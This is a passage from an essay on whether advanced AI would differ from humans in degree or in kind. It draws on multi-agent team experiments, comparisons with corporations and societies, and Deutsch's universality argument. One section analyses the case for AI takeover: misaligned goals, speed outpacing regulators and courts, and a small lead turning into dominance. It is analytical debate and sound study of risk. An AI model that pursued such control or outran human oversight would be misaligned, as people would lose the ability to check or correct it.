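Amdahl's law also fits teams of agents fairly well. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty small programming jobs. When they assigned the jobs in advance, teams gained the most speed on sets where 18 of the 20 jobs were independent. On sets where 16 depended on each other, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens to work only 1.13 times as fast. When agents chose their own jobs, they overwrote each other's files and sent more messages, and the median team was slower than one agent working alone. In *When the Mythical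 Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger ones.

Many reports of successful teams compare them with one agent that gets one attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten such an agent and for which there was also a fairer test, where the single agent answered several times and took a vote among its answers. The team's advantage disappeared in 53 of them. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A vote among five agents was right 74.7% of the time before they debated, but only 71.5% of the time afterwards. The agents had all read the same question, so they had no new information to share in the debate.

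Good design can reverse this result. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six programs that design teams automatically. A vote among five answers from one model usually beat the teams these programs designed, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on a financial task with a lot of material to search, a team the researchers designed by hand raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

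Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, explain when splitting a task among agents improves results. An agent makes more mistakes as it has more material to keep in view. A fresh agent avoids this problem, but something is lost at each handoff. Splitting helps once the harm from the extra material exceeds the harm from the handoffs. On a bookkeeping task, they measured both effects and predicted that a series of agents taking five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions. The series did better at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 transactions).

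With enough steps, the advantage becomes enormous. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Meyerson and colleagues in which agents solved a puzzle of a million steps without an error. Each agent saw only one step, and several agents voted on each step until one answer had a large enough lead. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of getting a million right in a row is about one in 10^4365. If agents vote until one answer leads by four, and their mistakes are independent, a step goes wrong about once in 100 million times, so the team has a 99% chance of finishing without an error. It needs only about four votes per step. In practice, the lone agent and the team differ in kind, although every vote comes from the same model. A company of people could use the same method, but each step depends on the one before, so at a minute per step the puzzle would take them almost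 two years of working day and night, however many people joined.

Results from late 2026 are mixed. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a test in which two recent models each built 50 web applications, alone and in teams. At medium effort, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol scored 77.6% alone and 84.9% in a team, but a single agent that thought for longer scored 89%. Teams did not significantly help Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At maximum effort, its teams cost $122 per application, compared with $24 for a single agent, and took more than twice as long. Each set-up ran only once.

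*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. They took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time that dozens of agents had needed for the first such proof two months earlier, and used a third as many output tokens. Team size doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the agents also ran a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof. Messages didn't overwhelm the team, because the agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, so most pairs never had to talk.

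Agents working as a team can also find different things from agents working separately. In a search for software flaws, Anthropic let 45 agents share a forum, and they found 266 flaws. Agents without contact found 21, and only 12 flaws were on both lists. The team used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. Where both groups searched the same parts, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. In another experiment, the researchers divided the relevant facts among the agents. Even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts.

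Naam concludes from such evidence that extra agents make AI faster more than they help it solve harder problems. OpenAI had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and many people credited a large swarm of agents. This seems to contradict Naam's conclusion, and would be strong evidence against it if a single agent with the same budget had failed.

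### Which limits disappear for software

Most of these teams face the same constraints as human ones, because they consist of separate minds that send each other text. Software doesn't have to keep working this way, and Arbital and *Superintelligence 5* together list five limits on human organisations that it could avoid.

The simplest difference is serial speed. Bostrom estimates that computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster, though a machine wouldn't necessarily think faster by the same factor. Without a deadline, a faster mind only gets more done. But if a decision takes an hour of human thought and is due within a second, no company can make it in time, however many people it employs, unless somebody saw it coming and prepared for it. On such tasks the difference is, in practice, one of kind.

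A second limit is the supply of good people. A company that needs a hundred more engineers has to find and train them, while a firm whose engineers are software could copy its best one. If ordinary engineers can do the job, copying changes only the amount of work done. If the job needs a hundred people as gifted as von Neumann at the same time, no human organisation can ever hire them, so the difference is again one of kind in practice. But copying does not make the best member any better, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams, that number has a ceiling no matter how large the team grows.

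Arbital assumes that the copies would cooperate and coordinate perfectly. The agents that overwrote each other's files had a common goal and still coordinated badly. Agents that serve different people face a further problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four situations in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Identical software is therefore not enough for perfect cooperation, although better methods of coordination might still achieve it.

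Shared memory would reduce the need to communicate. In a 2025 essay about fully automated firms, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel imagined copies of a chief executive overseeing every part of a company and then merging what they had learned. For most work, this would change only how much a firm could do, because the firm could grow past the size at which human colleagues spend all their time in meetings. But it could make it possible in practice to answer questions that depend on details known to different people, when nobody can tell which details matter. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did not share memory in this sense, because each still had to read the notes in the database.

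A single software mind could also be larger than a human brain, which has to fit inside a skull. A company that hires more people only gets more brains of the same size. If a problem requires holding more in view at once than any person can, a larger mind could solve it, while a human group could only work through it in small steps, which would take longer than the group has. Of the five changes, this is the strongest candidate for a new kind of ability in practice, but also the least certain. Nobody has shown that such problems are common. A larger mind would also have to use the extra material well, and on the bookkeeping task the model became less reliable as it had more to keep in view.

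The fifth limit is that a company can train its staff and reorganise their work, but it can't rewrite how their brains learn or reason. Arbital notes that companies' attempts at something similar tend to end in bureaucracy. An AI, or the engineers who build it, could change how every copy thinks. An edit that halved the time per step would only produce more of the same work, but one that increased tenfold the amount of material each copy could reason about reliably might let the copies solve problems that no number of the earlier ones could.

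## Whether companies and societies already exceed individuals in kind

Companies can design airliners that no engineer could design alone in a lifetime, and some writers conclude that superintelligence already exists. In *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, Slee (2023) calls corporations "already a superintelligence" and compares them to ant colonies, which farm, build roads and fight wars although no ant is in charge. Employees come and go while the company survives, and rival departments share power, so even the chief executive can act only within narrow limits. Slee also cites the economist Mancur Olson to argue that a group's actions may not reflect what its members want.

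*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion. It counts computers as part of the organisation that uses them and judges an organisation only by the skills it needs for its goals, so an oil company doesn't have to compose music. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute on AI risk, had told the post's author that organisations lack the versatility of people, because none is as good as a human at everything. But an organisation that wanted a novel could hire a novelist. The novel would be only as good as the novelist could write, however, and a superintelligence would have to do much better.

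People who accept the claim draw opposite conclusions from it. Some take comfort, since humanity has lived with companies for centuries. Others think companies are the real danger, and Slee wonders whether they have already displaced us, in the sense that the world now mainly serves their interests. The LessWrong post contains both views, since its title dismisses worries about AI and its last paragraphs suggest worrying about organisations instead. Arbital objects to both conclusions on the grounds that a company is at best a very atypical superintelligence, so calling it one is no reason to expect superintelligent AI to behave like a company.

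### Arbital's tests

Arbital instead rates companies on separate abilities. It considers them strongly superhuman at work that many people can do at once, such as designing an airliner. On other work, it rates them anywhere from below an ordinary person to the level of a very good one. At Go in 2010, for example, a company the size of Microsoft would have played about as well as its best player and lost to the world champion. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Nobody at DeepMind could play that well, so Arbital's verdict holds for what a company's employees can do themselves but not for what they can build.

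AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to beginners, offers the harder case of general relativity, which it says ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent. A commenter replied that clever enough organisation might let ordinary people emulate a greater mind. In principle it could, because people with pencils could simulate Einstein's brain cell by cell. If the brain has 100 trillion connections that each carry one signal a second, and a person can work out the effect of one signal a second, eight billion people would need about three and a half hours to simulate one second of thought. Simulating the eight years that Einstein spent on the theory would take them 100,000 years. This rules out only the crudest method, and nobody knows how much a better one could achieve. Einstein himself needed help with the geometry from his friend, the mathematician Marcel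 Grossmann.

Another test concerns beliefs. A system is "epistemically efficient" relative to you if you can never tell in which direction its estimates are wrong. The share prices of large companies come close. If traders could see that a share would be worth 10% more next month, they would buy it now and push the price up. According to Arbital, the companies themselves fail the test, and their share prices often fall after they do something stupid, which means investors saw a mistake the managers had missed.

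Some direct evidence for this comes from a 2015 study by the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz of prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, where employees bet on matters such as future sales. At all three, the markets beat the forecasts of the firms' own experts, reducing the average squared error by up to 25%. Arbital points out that very few companies run such markets, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Managers know things that outsiders don't, such as last week's sales, so the evidence concerns companies' judgement more than their information. It also applies to companies but not to groups in general, because a stock market is a group of people too, and in practice it differs in kind from its members. An investor who knew everything the other traders knew could set equally good prices, but nobody could learn it all in time.

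Strategies are harder to pool than beliefs. According to Arbital, there is no known method that does for plans what markets do for beliefs, and companies usually plan worse than their cleverest employee. In 1975 Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera, but the company kept relying on film and filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Examples like this are easy to pick in hindsight, though, because people forget the employees whose rejected ideas would have failed. To show that outsiders can improve on a company's strategy, we would have to record their advice beforehand and count how often it was better. If it often was, that would show that people can still correct companies, but not that companies rank below individuals, whose friends can often see that they are making a mistake.

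The last test is whether people can foresee what a company will do. Someone who could predict a chess grandmaster's every move could play as well as the grandmaster, so a much cleverer opponent is bound to be surprising. In the extreme case, people could not even list the kinds of things the opponent might try. According to Arbital, companies are not like this because they consist of people, and outsiders can usually think of the same ideas unless the company's researchers have made a secret discovery. The history of the atomic bomb supports both this claim and its exception. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and worked out why. Yet Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on fission for Germany, at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima.

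The fact that an organisation consists of people is a weak reason by itself, though, because brains consist of cells and no cell can play chess. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They write that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". But an economist could have explained this role to him, which suggests that he lacked information rather than the ability to understand. Organisations also have unplanned effects that can surprise everyone, such as financial crises, but these are not abilities the organisation can use, so Arbital's verdict holds for deliberate plans.

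These verdicts apply to companies in which people do the thinking. If the LessWrong post is right to count computers as part of the company, a company can exceed its staff at whatever its software does better, and it can also rewrite that software. As software takes over more of the work, comparing AI with a company will mean comparing it with a company that is mostly AI.

### The genius in the Stone Age

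Much of what people can do comes from society as a whole and not from any company. Grace writes that without a culture to draw on, human intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob isn't cleverer, but he has inherited what people discovered since Alice's time. Banks and the internet also let him deal with millions of strangers, while Alice can hope for at most an occasional meeting of several tribes.

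Alice could never have got Bob's drinks in her lifetime, so in practice they differ in kind, although their brains are alike. But little of the ability is Bob's own, because he relies on a society that can do these things. If he travelled back to Alice's time with no possessions, he would probably do worse than she does.

This is why Grace doesn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match a society. She thinks people who imagine such an AI quickly inventing better weapons than ours are off by a factor of about a hundred thousand, the number of people who worked on the Manhattan Project. If the project took three years and its work divided perfectly, adding an AI that could do the work of ten members would have finished the bomb about two and a half hours sooner.

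This way of counting exaggerates the gap in thinking, because most of those people built and ran factories. It also treats everyone's contribution as equal, when one person can speed up a whole project by solving a problem that is holding up everyone else. Von Neumann, for example, helped work out how explosives could squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly. Grace accepts that the project might have taken twice as much labour without certain people, though she suspects they were more often managers than scientists.

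There may also be a great many AIs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, higher spending and more efficient programs. If that continued and all of it went into running copies, people who could run one AI today could run 100,000 in five years. This would close Grace's gap through numbers alone, without any AI becoming smarter, so the difference would be one of degree.

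An AI also doesn't have to start where Alice did. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Grace guesses that AI will absorb it better than people do and will also coordinate better. She concedes that if so, her correction may not much change how AI systems would fare in competition with people. Some knowledge is not in any book. People pick it up by copying their colleagues, or engineers have built it into a machine whose owner doesn't understand it. AI systems could probably acquire much of this knowledge too, but only if people let them into the workplaces where it exists. People could also refuse to let them own property or sign contracts.

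An AI that has read everything has an advantage over an individual, but not over a society with the same libraries. To get ahead of society, AI systems would have to produce new knowledge faster than people do. Genewein and colleagues think these systems might eventually do so, because engineers can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

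### Whether the case for danger proves too much

Grace also uses companies to challenge the usual argument that advanced AI would be dangerous. The argument is that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that these goals will differ from human goals in ways that matter, and that the systems will be able to take control. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Companies pursue goals, nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goal, and companies can do far more than any individual. Yet hardly anyone expects companies to wipe out humanity, so the argument must be missing something.

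Looking only at companies may make human organisations seem safer than they are. Governments are more powerful than companies, and some have built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity.

Grace expects people to reply that companies consist of humans, or are not smart or coherent enough. Any of these replies may be true, but then anyone making the argument about AI has to mention it and show that AI is different in that respect.

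Companies differ structurally from an AI because they consist of people. Arbital notes that even a tobacco company's staff might balk at being turned into paperclips, the standard example of what an AI with a badly chosen goal might do to us. An AI need not have any parts that would object. This difference is unrelated to how well either system performs, and it can shrink gradually, since a company that replaces half its staff with software has half as many people who might refuse an order or call the police.

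Speed is a difference in degree, but past some threshold it can prevent others from keeping up. Rivals, courts and journalists think as fast as a company does, so they can usually keep up with it. Suppose a regulator needs two weeks to get a court order. If a company needs a year to plan a fraud, the regulator has plenty of time, but an AI that thinks a thousand times faster could do the same planning in about nine hours. The AI would still have to wait for other people to sign things and move money, which would give the regulator some more time.

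People within a company also have different interests. A manager who breaks the law for the company's benefit risks prison and gets only part of the gain, so the company doesn't pursue its goals by every available means. This too is a matter of degree, because five relatives who run a firm may want nearly the same things. Copies of an AI might be even more united, if they can avoid the coordination failures of today's agent teams.

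Finally, companies operate among other companies and governments that are at least as capable. This is a fact about their surroundings, so it would also be true of one of a thousand similar AI systems, but not of a single AI far ahead of the rest. Arbital suggests that speed could turn a small lead into a large one. If the second-best project were two months behind and the leading AI thought a thousand times faster than people, the AI would have the equivalent of about 167 years to think before the other project caught up.

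Grace is right that superhuman ability and the wrong goals are not enough for a catastrophe. The case for danger also depends on the AI being faster or more united than a company, or having weaker rivals. Most of these are differences in degree that matter only if they are large enough.

### People with tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison between AI and unaided people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have long increased with tools. By this standard, they argue, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors, although their biology is the same.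 If AI is another tool, the fair comparison is with people who have AI.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, answers the charge of incoherence. It cites a half-serious 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and others that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human, since "larger" might refer to height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is still larger than a human, so a vague scale can give clear answers when the gap is wide. But size is a matter of degree, so the example doesn't support the view that superintelligence would differ in kind.

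Grace also thinks that human ability grows as tools improve. An AI that made pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. She thinks an independent AI might keep three advantages over people with tools. There may be no way to build a tool with the same ability, an AI can take the final goal into account at every step, and using one's own mind is smoother than using a tool. The last advantage matters most for small, fast tasks. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, for example, but has less of an advantage when buying a house, because anyone can get out a calculator first.

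AI can hardly ever exceed this baseline, because people who can use an AI can do whatever it does, however capable it becomes. Genewein and colleagues raise an extreme form of the same problem, in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one first. They therefore limit the tools people can use, and require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They also consider defining an AI as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results.

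In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Today people add little or nothing to the best chess programs. A person with such a program still plays superhuman chess, but only by copying its moves. Comparing AI with people who have AI therefore measures whether people still contribute. To find out whether AI can do things that groups of people cannot, we have to compare it with groups without AI.

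Narayanan (2026) has since written, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the view is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself repeatedly. He hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, add that developers can aim either to replace people or to make teams of people and models more powerful. If they are right, how long people go on contributing depends partly on what developers choose to build.

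### AI as a society

Evans and colleagues think advanced AI will be a society. They call it "almost certainly wrong" to expect a single giant mind, because human intelligence is already collective and past leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living together. Language let people build on knowledge that none of them could have worked out alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions pursue plans for longer than a human lifetime. Language models, which are trained on what people have written, are the next step.

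If this history is right, an AI society could continue the pattern and still differ in kind from ours. Each step so far let societies do things that earlier ones could not have done in practice, as the gap between Alice and Bob shows.

Evans and colleagues also see societies inside single models. In an earlier study, some of them looked at the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write out before they answer. It often took the form of a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections, although nobody had trained the models to do this. When the researchers strengthened the conversational style, the models did better on hard problems. This is good evidence that arguing with oneself helps, but weaker evidence about the future of AI, because all the "speakers" share one network and can read every word of the debate. That makes them more like one person weighing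 up a decision than a committee. In some of the tests of AI teams, a single agent that thought for longer also did better than a team.

An AI society would in any case have a different structure from a human one. Agents can already split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. Genewein and colleagues describe a way for copies to share experience more directly than by exchanging text. Each copy works out how its own experience should change its internal settings, and every copy then receives the average of these changes. Human colleagues can't share experience this way. If a thousand copies of an AI each learned a different trade, they could all end up with whatever part of the thousand trades survived the averaging.

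## The argument that every general intelligence has the same range

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, accepts that an AI could think much faster than people and remember much more, but he denies that it could understand anything people can't. In his view there is only one kind of general intelligence, and humans already have it. If he is right, AGI can't in principle differ from people in kind, and any difference in practice will last only until people have better tools.

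### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made this case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Dwarkesh Patel later questioned him about it at length in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Patel's podcast. The argument below draws on both.

1. Brains are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. (Computation)
2. The only limits that come from a brain's hardware are therefore limits of speed and memory. (Computation)
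3. People can extend both with tools, up to the level of any other being. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. (Computation)
4. No part of the world is explicable only to superhumans. To believe in such a region would amount to believing in the supernatural. (Explanation)
5. AGI and humans therefore have the same range. Each can in principle understand whatever the other can. (Both)

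Deutsch calls a mind with this range a universal explainer. The range includes science, art, falling in love, and being good or evil.

The argument also needs a link between computation and explanation, because a brain that can run any program might still be unable to come up with every explanation. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by a supporter, treats the link as automatic, and says that people's universality "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis". But that thesis covers only which calculations a step-by-step procedure can carry out, not who can invent the procedure.

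By AGI, Deutsch means a system that is itself a universal explainer. He told Patel that an AGI could have had the idea for the smartphone, but that no lesser AI could. On this definition AGI automatically has the same range as any other universal explainer, so what remains in doubt is whether people are universal explainers. An AI that counts as AGI only because it does well at many tasks might fall outside the argument. (Deutsch has kept up an interest in what current AI lacks. In July 2026 he led a discussion on the limitations of large language models for the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme.)

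### Running a program and finding one

People can simulate a Turing machine only if they don't make too many mistakes. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thought people were too inaccurate, and another, who had emulated such a machine for a class, thought even a massive team would struggle. But people could correct random errors by repeating each step until one answer had a clear lead, much as the AI agents did by voting in the million-step puzzle.

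Memory is a stricter limit, because a true Turing machine never runs out of it. Brains and computers have finite memory, so they are only approximately Turing-complete, and an AGI would be too.

The first step of the argument is therefore roughly true, but it is also true of things that understand very little, such as a cheap laptop, which is Turing-complete in the same sense as a brain. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons. On this view, apes have the hardware to understand quantum theory and lack only the program. Our brains might likewise be able to run a better mind than ours, but we have neither the program nor a practical way to find it.

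A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* imagined giving a monkey an incredibly fast universal computer. The monkey might know it wanted bananas, but it would have no idea how to use the computer to get them. The commenter expected to do better than the monkey, but still didn't expect to know how to change everything in the world that needed changing.

In principle, a mind could find any program without being clever, by trying them all. But if each character is one of 256, there are about 2 × 10^96 possible programs of only 40 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Someone would also have to recognise the right program. So in practice, a mind that can go almost straight to a good program differs in kind from one that has to search blindly, even if both can run the program once they have it.

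A person can also carry out every step of a program without understanding the result. If a chess program needs ten billion operations to choose a move, a person doing one operation a second could work out the same move in about 317 years. They would then know the move, but might have no more idea why it is good than someone who had read it off a screen.

### What tools add

Deutsch concedes that speed matters in practice. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and he told Patel that many instances of it would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. That limit applies to AGI too. Speed separates AGI from people only on problems that an AGI could solve in time and people could not, and Deutsch thinks people can close that gap by adding hardware.

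Patel doubted that people could expand their speed and memory so easily. Even if they could, they might not understand the results themselves. Deutsch's book quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Einstein could write down a long calculation, read it back and carry on reasoning with the result in his own head, but a more powerful aid might do the reasoning itself. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, so that the people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Perhaps the room as a whole understands Chinese, but the man doesn't, and somebody who passed on an AGI's explanations could be in his position.

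Deutsch has in mind a better aid, which connects directly to the brain. He developed the idea in answer to another objection, that some thoughts might need special hardware as well as speed and memory. If someone were born without the part of the brain that people need for love or mathematical insight, he said, engineers could in principle replace it. The missing part would have communicated with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job. The person would then feel love or have the insight.

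This is a good reply to the claim that only one material or one kind of organ can have certain thoughts. But it shifts the argument from people as they are to people with added hardware. A five-year-old may grow into an adult who understands calculus, but that adult still can't explain it to a five-year-old. Similarly, a person with enough new hardware might understand everything an AGI does while people without it understood none of it. Deutsch's argument would then be right about people's indirect reach but wrong about their direct reach. And if the new hardware can be as capable as an AGI, the comparison has the same problem as comparing AI with people who have AI.

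### Whether only superhumans could explain some things

The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch answers that this amounts to saying the world is not explicable. He argues that if we accept a realm that only superhumans can explain, we might as well have kept the Greek myth in which winter comes because Persephone has gone to the underworld.

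This reply conflates two claims. Rees suggests that some things have explanations that people can't grasp, while a believer in the supernatural may think that they have no explanation. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. To conclude that something has no explanation because humans can't explain it, Deutsch has to assume that humans can grasp every explanation, which is what he set out to prove.

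Patel asked what could show that some problems are beyond us. Deutsch said that no experiment could, because his view is philosophical. His case rests on the weakness of claims that particular problems are insoluble. Without a reason, he said, one could just as well claim anything, even that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was reciting a prepared script. Mathematicians, by contrast, have proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle them.

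Even if a limit is proven, people may still be able to understand a lot. Deutsch said that if the laws of physics contained a function f(x) that nobody could calculate, physicists could still write "f(x)" in their equations and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions but would still understand the physical world.

He is right to ask for good reasons to believe in a barrier, but a lack of them is not itself a good reason to believe that there is none. Denying the barrier requires reasons too. If there were a barrier, people might also be unable to understand why they can't cross it. Chimpanzees can't explain why quantum theory is beyond them, although people can make a fair start on explaining why it is.

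Deutsch also has a positive reason for thinking that people can explain everything. He argues that some abilities become universal in a single jump, and number systems are one of his examples. With ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place, people can write any whole number. But a system can be universal within one domain and not beyond it. Whole-number notation can't express one half without a new symbol. Human thought may likewise have made a jump that lets people find any explanation of a certain type, but not explanations of other types.

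Patel asked whether all people are universal explainers. He said a literacy survey had found that more than a fifth of Americans couldn't total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could invent a theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that such a large group could not all have defective brains, so the difference must be in their mental software. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to learn, whereas his own relatives had learned new languages quickly when they had to emigrate.

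Patel thought it simpler to say that some people have less cognitive power, and pointed out that identical twins raised in different families still get similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that adults may unknowingly respond to some trait that twins share, and treat both children in a way that affects their scores. That is possible, but he couldn't name the trait. His account is also hard to test, because if someone tries to learn quantum theory and fails, he can always say that they didn't want it enough.

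Patel's evidence doesn't refute Deutsch either. People who find a subject hard may only be slower at it or able to hold less in mind, and Deutsch already allows for such differences. But the evidence does show that his conclusion implies little about what people can do in practice. If everyone who can't total a deposit slip has the same range as Einstein, then people could have the same range as an AGI and still be too far behind it to catch up.

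### Faster computers and better algorithms

A participant in the 2014 discussion of *Superintelligence 5* asked whether quality superintelligence is just a form of speed, if people and superintelligences can in principle carry out the same computations. Another replied that improvements in speed and quality look different from outside. As a computer gradually gets faster, the time it needs for each task falls gradually too, whereas better algorithms can

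 suddenly reduce the time it needs for some tasks.

The travelling salesman problem illustrates this. The obvious method is to check every route, and for n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 routes, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that needs only about n² × 2^n steps, because it never works out the best way through the same group of cities twice. The table compares the two methods on a computer that checks a billion routes, or performs a billion steps, every second.

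| Cities | Checking every route | The same on a computer a million times faster | Held and Karp's method on the original computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 44 seconds | less than a thousandth of a second | less than a hundredth of a second |
| 20 | 1.9 years | 1 minute | 0.4 seconds |
| 25 | 10 million years | 10 years | 21 seconds |
| 30 | 140 trillion years | 140 million years | 16 minutes |

A computer that checked every route would have to be about 5 × 10^18 times faster to match the better algorithm with 30 cities, and about 4 × 10^24 times faster with 35. No fixed increase in speed is equivalent to the better algorithm, so quality can't be reduced to speed.

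The commenter's own example concerned the quality of an answer. The task is to divide the points in a network of points and links into two groups, so that the number of links between the groups is within 15% of the maximum possible. For a long time, the best fast methods could guarantee only about half the maximum, which one can get on average by tossing a coin for each point. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method that guarantees nearly 88%. This gave the task its first known fast solution, without any change in computer hardware.

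These are still only differences in practice, because a slow method would reach the same result if it had unlimited time. Speed and quality are also hard to separate. Another participant observed that a mind that searches through plans ten times faster may look like one with better judgement, and that a scientist can reduce errors by designing better experiments or by running more of them. Speed can also lead to better algorithms. If a person would need 50 years of thought to discover one, a similar mind running a million times faster would need 26 minutes.

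That calculation assumes that the person would eventually have made the discovery, which is the part of Deutsch's argument still in doubt. People did find both of the better methods above. Once somebody publishes an algorithm, anyone with a computer can use it, so an AGI that found new ones would keep its lead only by keeping them secret or continuing to find them faster than people could.

### LeCun and Hassabis

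Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people are not general at all. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that our apparent generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. As evidence, he said that people are terrible at chess because they can't explore or remember enough sequences of moves.

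Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that both brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

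The two men agree about most of the facts. Hassabis accepts that even Magnus Carlsen doesn't play perfect chess, because he has limited memory and limited time for each move. LeCun is discussing what people can do within those limits, while Hassabis is discussing what they could do without them. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun also expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. A commenter there suggests that a reasonable version of his complaint would be about the term "AGI". Hassabis considers AI models general but doesn't conclude from this that they already match people. A month after the exchange, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

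Neither LeCun's example nor Hassabis's settles the question. LeCun blames people's weakness at chess on speed and memory, the two limits Deutsch allows. Boeing built the 747 that Hassabis cites by drawing on earlier engineering, so it is better evidence of what people can do together over generations than of the range of one brain.

### Specialists and the no-free-lunch theorem

Two months later, LeCun developed his side of the argument in a paper with Goldfeder and two other co-authors. They ask, "Is Magnus actually any good at chess?" and answer that he is good only by human standards, since programmers can now easily write a program that plays much better. They argue that humans seem general to themselves because they judge generality by the tasks humans can do. Many animals can do things humans can't, such as finding their way by echoes.

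In practice, Carlsen and the program differ in kind, because he could never match its play within the time limits of a game. But chess doesn't show that there are ideas people can't grasp, since people wrote the program and can understand how it searches.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, no method of learning or searching does better than any other on average over all possible problems. For example, a lamp with two switches has four settings, and the lamp may be on or off at each, so there are 16 possible ways to wire it. Someone who has tried three settings has narrowed these down to two, one with the lamp on at the fourth setting and one with it off. If all 16 were equally likely at the start, any method of predicting the fourth setting has a 50% chance of being right.

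But electricians wire real lamps in a few sensible ways, so somebody who knows about wiring will usually guess right. To do better than chance, a learner has to assume something about the problems it will meet, and its assumptions will be wrong for some imaginable problems. The paper concludes that no system can be good at everything computable.

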